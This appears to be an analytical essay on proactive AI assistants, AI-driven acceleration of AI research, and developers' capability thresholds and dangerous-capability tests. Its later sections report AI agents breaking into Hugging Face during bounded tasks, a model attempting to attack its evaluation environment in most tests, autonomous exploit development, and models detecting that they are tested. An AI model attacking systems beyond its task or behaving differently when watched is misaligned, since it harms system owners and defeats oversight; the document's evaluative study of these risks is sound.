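An AI that does a one-hour investigation while its engineer is away for ten hours saves only one hour. A faster AI would save even less time on each job. To use the whole night, the AI has to continue to further steps, and at ten minutes each, it would need 60. An AI that guesses its engineer's next instruction with 90% accuracy would average only nine correct guesses before its first wrong one. If it had a goal, such as finding the cause of the problem and testing a repair, it could keep working for as long as its own judgement remained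 sound.

Choosing a research direction is harder to reduce to a routine task, because the records may not show that the choice was wrong. A laboratory could spend a year improving a training method that has no future, yet finish every experiment on time and complete every table. The records also won't contain a better idea that nobody had. An assistant might still help by finding a new paper that undermines the method, but someone then has to decide whether the paper is right and whether it justifies abandoning a year's work.

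OpenAI's own scientific example leaves that decision to the scientist. Engadget describes a scientist who has a dot add new data to a paper as the laboratory tests produce it. The scientist has already chosen the question, designed the tests and planned the paper. OpenAI also says that dots help executives prepare for meetings by pulling together recent changes and researching open questions in the background, while the leaders weigh the tradeoffs. Both uses would leave a research director in charge of the direction but free some of her time, which could matter a good deal if the work is held up waiting for her.

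In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, the reviewer connected a dot to his email and learned something about his forthcoming book that even his publisher didn't know. Finding a fact that nobody involved had noticed is more like research than paying a bill is, which suggests that the line between the two kinds of task isn't completely fixed. An assistant that read all of a laboratory's results might occasionally find a pattern that the researchers had missed. But the reviewer tells the story because it surprised him, and a single success doesn't show how many useless discoveries a dot makes for each good one.

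### What the popularity of these assistants can show

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to *OpenAI's Dots explained* in The Indian Express. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, observed that it was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch. These are good signs for Meta, but downloads don't measure whether people accept Muse's suggestions, because someone who downloads it to book a holiday and ignores every suggestion counts as much as someone who accepts them all.

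Meta's launch post and OpenAI's December announcement describe many kinds of help, but neither gives the share of unprompted offers that users accept. More useful figures would also include how often people reverse what an assistant has done, how many of the accepted offers they would have requested anyway, and how many needs the assistant missed. The companies could easily count reversals, but they would have to ask people about missed needs.

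OpenAI had reason to want such figures. It first limited dots to its Pro subscribers. When Ortiz asked why, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that dots need a lot of computing power and that a small release would help the company learn how people use them (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). Computing power also matters for a laboratory, because an assistant that checks everything every few hours uses chips that could be running experiments. Its unprompted work has to be worth more than the experiments it displaces.

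Siegler, an investor who writes about technology, thinks proactivity is key to whether these assistants succeed. He argues that many people don't know what to ask for and stop after trying one thing a friend suggested. An assistant that acts first gives them a reason to come back. He finds the messages from his own assistants useful nearly every day, and thinks that saving even five minutes per task adds up.

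He may well be right about consumers, but his commercial reason for building proactive assistants hardly applies to AI researchers. A researcher at a leading laboratory doesn't need persuading to use AI, and usually has more experiments in mind than she has the chips to run. If companies train their assistants to keep customers interested, the assistants may get better at starting conversations without getting better at research.

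The timing also suggests that research can speed up without these products. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic over the period since October 2025, but the company didn't offer Duet to customers until October 2026, when that period was nearly over. Its staff may have used early versions before then, so the timing isn't conclusive.

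## What safety thresholds and dangerous-capability tests require

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which the company adds protections or stops developing a model. These frameworks are useful evidence because specialists had to write down which abilities worried them. But a threshold only triggers precautions, so a model may be dangerous before reaching it or may never do harm after crossing it.

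None of the thresholds in this section mentions anticipating people, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests why. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and identify a plausible route from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to undo. Request prediction was probably left out because nobody has found a route from it to harm that severe, except through faster AI research, which has its own thresholds. Difficulty of measurement is probably not the reason, since Tang and colleagues have measured request prediction.

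### Thresholds for AI research and hacking

OpenAI's framework has two levels. High means a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means it creates a new kind of danger. The table compares both levels with the thresholds of two other developers. "Hardened" systems have strong protections against attack.

| Threshold | What would reach it | Does it require abstract goals? | Does it require anticipating people? |
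|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI research, High | The same impact as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No, though such an assistant could take them | No |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, *or* a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Probably for the scientist, not for the speed | No |
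| Anthropic, AI research | Twice the 2018–2024 rate of progress in AI capabilities | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, because of AI | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, automation | Full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Probably | No |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, *or* automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | No | No |
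| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, *or* carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone | Only for attacks from a goal alone | No |

OpenAI's definition of its Critical level for hacking joins its criteria with "or", so a model can reach that level without being able to plan attacks from a high-level goal.

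The Google DeepMind rows follow the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which treats speed and automation as separate thresholds. OpenAI combines them and describes its Critical level for AI research as full automation, but a laboratory could meet the speed condition with people still in charge. Suppose human direction took 10% of the time needed to develop a generation of models in 2024, and AI now does the rest nine times as fast. Development then takes 20% of the original time, which is the required fivefold speed-up, though people still give every instruction. If experiments that AI can't shorten took another 20% of the original time, the speed-up could not exceed 3.3 times.

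*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a fivefold speed-up is too late a warning. By its estimate, about three years' worth of progress could happen before the warning came. That fits if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old speed equals 35 months of ordinary progress. If it means three, the figure is still 15 months. But OpenAI would also reach the Critical level as soon as it had a superhuman research scientist, which might happen earlier.

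The essay proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This would be easier to check than OpenAI's own condition. However, AI agents have already completed months' worth of easily checked software work while doing much worse at research, so a time horizon based on clear-cut tasks could pass two months before AI can speed up research very much.

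### Anthropic's twofold yardstick

Anthropic used to define one of its thresholds by a type of job. The change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists two AI research thresholds from March 2025: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and to speed up AI progress dramatically. In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That wording could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

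The clarification makes the threshold much harder to reach. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in October would easily pass a twofold productivity threshold, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI capabilities are improving. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, found in September 2026 that the company had not reached a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

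METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is close to the yardstick. But METR compared progress since October 2025 with Anthropic's earlier progress, while the yardstick has a 2018–2024 baseline and counts only the acceleration due to AI.

Even with a perfect measure of progress, it would be hard to tell how much of a speedup came from AI. Suppose AI capabilities improve 2.4 times as fast as they used to, and extra chips and staff alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast. AI's contribution is then a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If extra chips and staff would have made progress only 1.1 times as fast, AI's contribution is a factor of about 2.2, which is above it. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so two careful people could look at the same records and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

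Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with its previous threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

The threshold depends only on the result. Anthropic's automation index measures how much research Claude leads, which doesn't directly affect whether a company crosses the threshold. A company could cross it with AI that carries out specified tasks, if enough of the company's progress comes from such tasks.

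### Danger before full automation

In part of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part in May and objected that the argument left out substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation, which could also contribute to the danger.

In the fivefold example, people still direct every project, so a company that looked only for full automation would find nothing to report. But the laboratory makes five years of progress in one, which leaves everyone else much less time to prepare for new weapons or to notice that a model has become dangerous.

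Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model, which METR also criticized. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By then, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. Both are good reasons to consider the risk low for a model that many outsiders had used for months, but the lack of public reports would be much weaker evidence about a model that a company was still using only internally.

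Anthropic appears to have accepted at least some of the criticism. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to its public report.

If METR is right, a threshold that requires full automation is a poor guide to which abilities an AI system must have to be dangerous. Full automation would probably require AI that can take abstract goals, but AI that partly or entirely lacks this ability could cause a dangerous acceleration earlier.

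### Testing for self-improvement

OpenAI's tests for AI research consist almost entirely of specified tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five:

1. Finding bugs in past OpenAI experiments.
2. Making code run faster on the company's own chips.
3. Training a small language model as quickly as possible.
4. Improving an existing model within five hours.
5. Competing in data-science contests.

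In each case, OpenAI chose the problem and the way of scoring it.

The training test shows how little room this leaves for disagreement about success. If the original training code takes time *t*₀ and the AI's version takes *t*, the score is

(*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original code. OpenAI notes that even a good score doesn't show that an AI could design and run a full-size training project.

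The bug test is closer to everyday research. It contains 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI chose it partly because the company expects debugging to improve before other research skills. GPT-6 Astra solved about 78% of the tasks, better than the previous model but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

Six of the tasks require the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. This takes something like research judgement, but the model doesn't need to predict what someone will request, because the faults are in the experiments themselves.

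These tests are better at finding useful skills than at measuring the threshold, which concerns a model's total impact on OpenAI's research. A model could get full marks on all five and have only a modest impact if researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips. It could also miss many of the bugs and still have a large impact by running thousands of useful experiments.

The Astra system card includes outside testing of hacking and biological skills, but the self-improvement tests it describes are OpenAI's own. The forum essay criticized OpenAI for the same reliance on its own tests with an earlier model. The bug test would be especially hard for independent testers to reproduce because it uses confidential experiments.

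### Why OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Both documents repeat the framework's wording, so the Critical level still included attacks by a model "given only a high level desired goal".

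OpenAI gave a different reason for its decision. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This matches the alternative condition, about finding and exploiting flaws without human help.

The tests behind the decision still gave Astra a good deal of freedom. People who use AI to look for security flaws usually suggest ideas, point it to parts of a program they know well and stop it from pursuing dead ends. OpenAI tested what Astra could do without this help. Its experts gave the model an objective, the target software and standard tools, then supervised only to ensure safety and check the results. They weren't allowed to share their knowledge or influence the direction of the research.

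In one test, Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In another test, it produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Astra therefore worked for many hours on a goal without being given a method. But the goal was fairly specific, because OpenAI had chosen the target and a working attack would show that Astra had succeeded. A high-level goal would also leave the choice of targets and overall strategy to the model. People remained useful in the browser test, where experts found that the first success didn't count.

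Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion under different conditions. Its own tests gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access.

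The published evidence doesn't quite settle whether Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes two such targets in its own expert tests and sensibly withholds their names, because the software may still have the flaws. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the decision on trust. If OpenAI was wrong, it probably erred towards caution, since the Critical level required it to add protections and delayed the release.

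The wording may change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that extended beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes that developers share thresholds based on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people and other systems can still monitor the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the ability to monitor a model depends on how reliably they can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning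 and actions.

A threshold of this kind wouldn't depend directly on whether a model can take abstract goals. Predicting text is a very general form of anticipation. A model could predict encyclopedias and computer code extremely well and still be poor at predicting what a particular laboratory director will ask for next.

### Dangerous skills on bounded tasks

Hacking tests also show how dangerous a model can be when people choose its task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated attack with 32 steps. An AI model first completed the whole attack in April 2026.

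If a model had the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps and couldn't try again, it would need a 97.9% chance at each to finish half the time. With a 90% chance at each step, it would finish about one attempt in 29. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so they can finish with a lower success rate per try. Soares considers this ability to recover essential for long projects, and here models show it in an exercise whose goal people set beforehand.

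A simulation doesn't prove that the same attack would work against a real company, where staff might notice it and respond. But a real attacker could supply the goal, as the Institute did, and wouldn't need an AI that anticipates requests.

The argument for anticipation is stronger for biological weapons. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that give substantial help to people with only basic training who want to create known threats. These people may not know what to ask, so a model that worked out what they had overlooked could be more dangerous than one that only answered their questions. The threshold still doesn't require anticipation, because a model could reach it by answering ordinary questions well enough.

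A bounded task can also lead to harm that nobody intends. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had only a set of tests to complete. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it is better at hacking.

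Both models had the same bounded tasks, so neither the breadth of the goal nor hacking skill can explain the difference. OpenAI credits Astra's training, which emphasised staying within the limits of a task more. The result is encouraging but may not hold in other settings, partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

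To prevent another incident, OpenAI has limited what its models can reach rather than relying on narrow goals. It now believes developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access.
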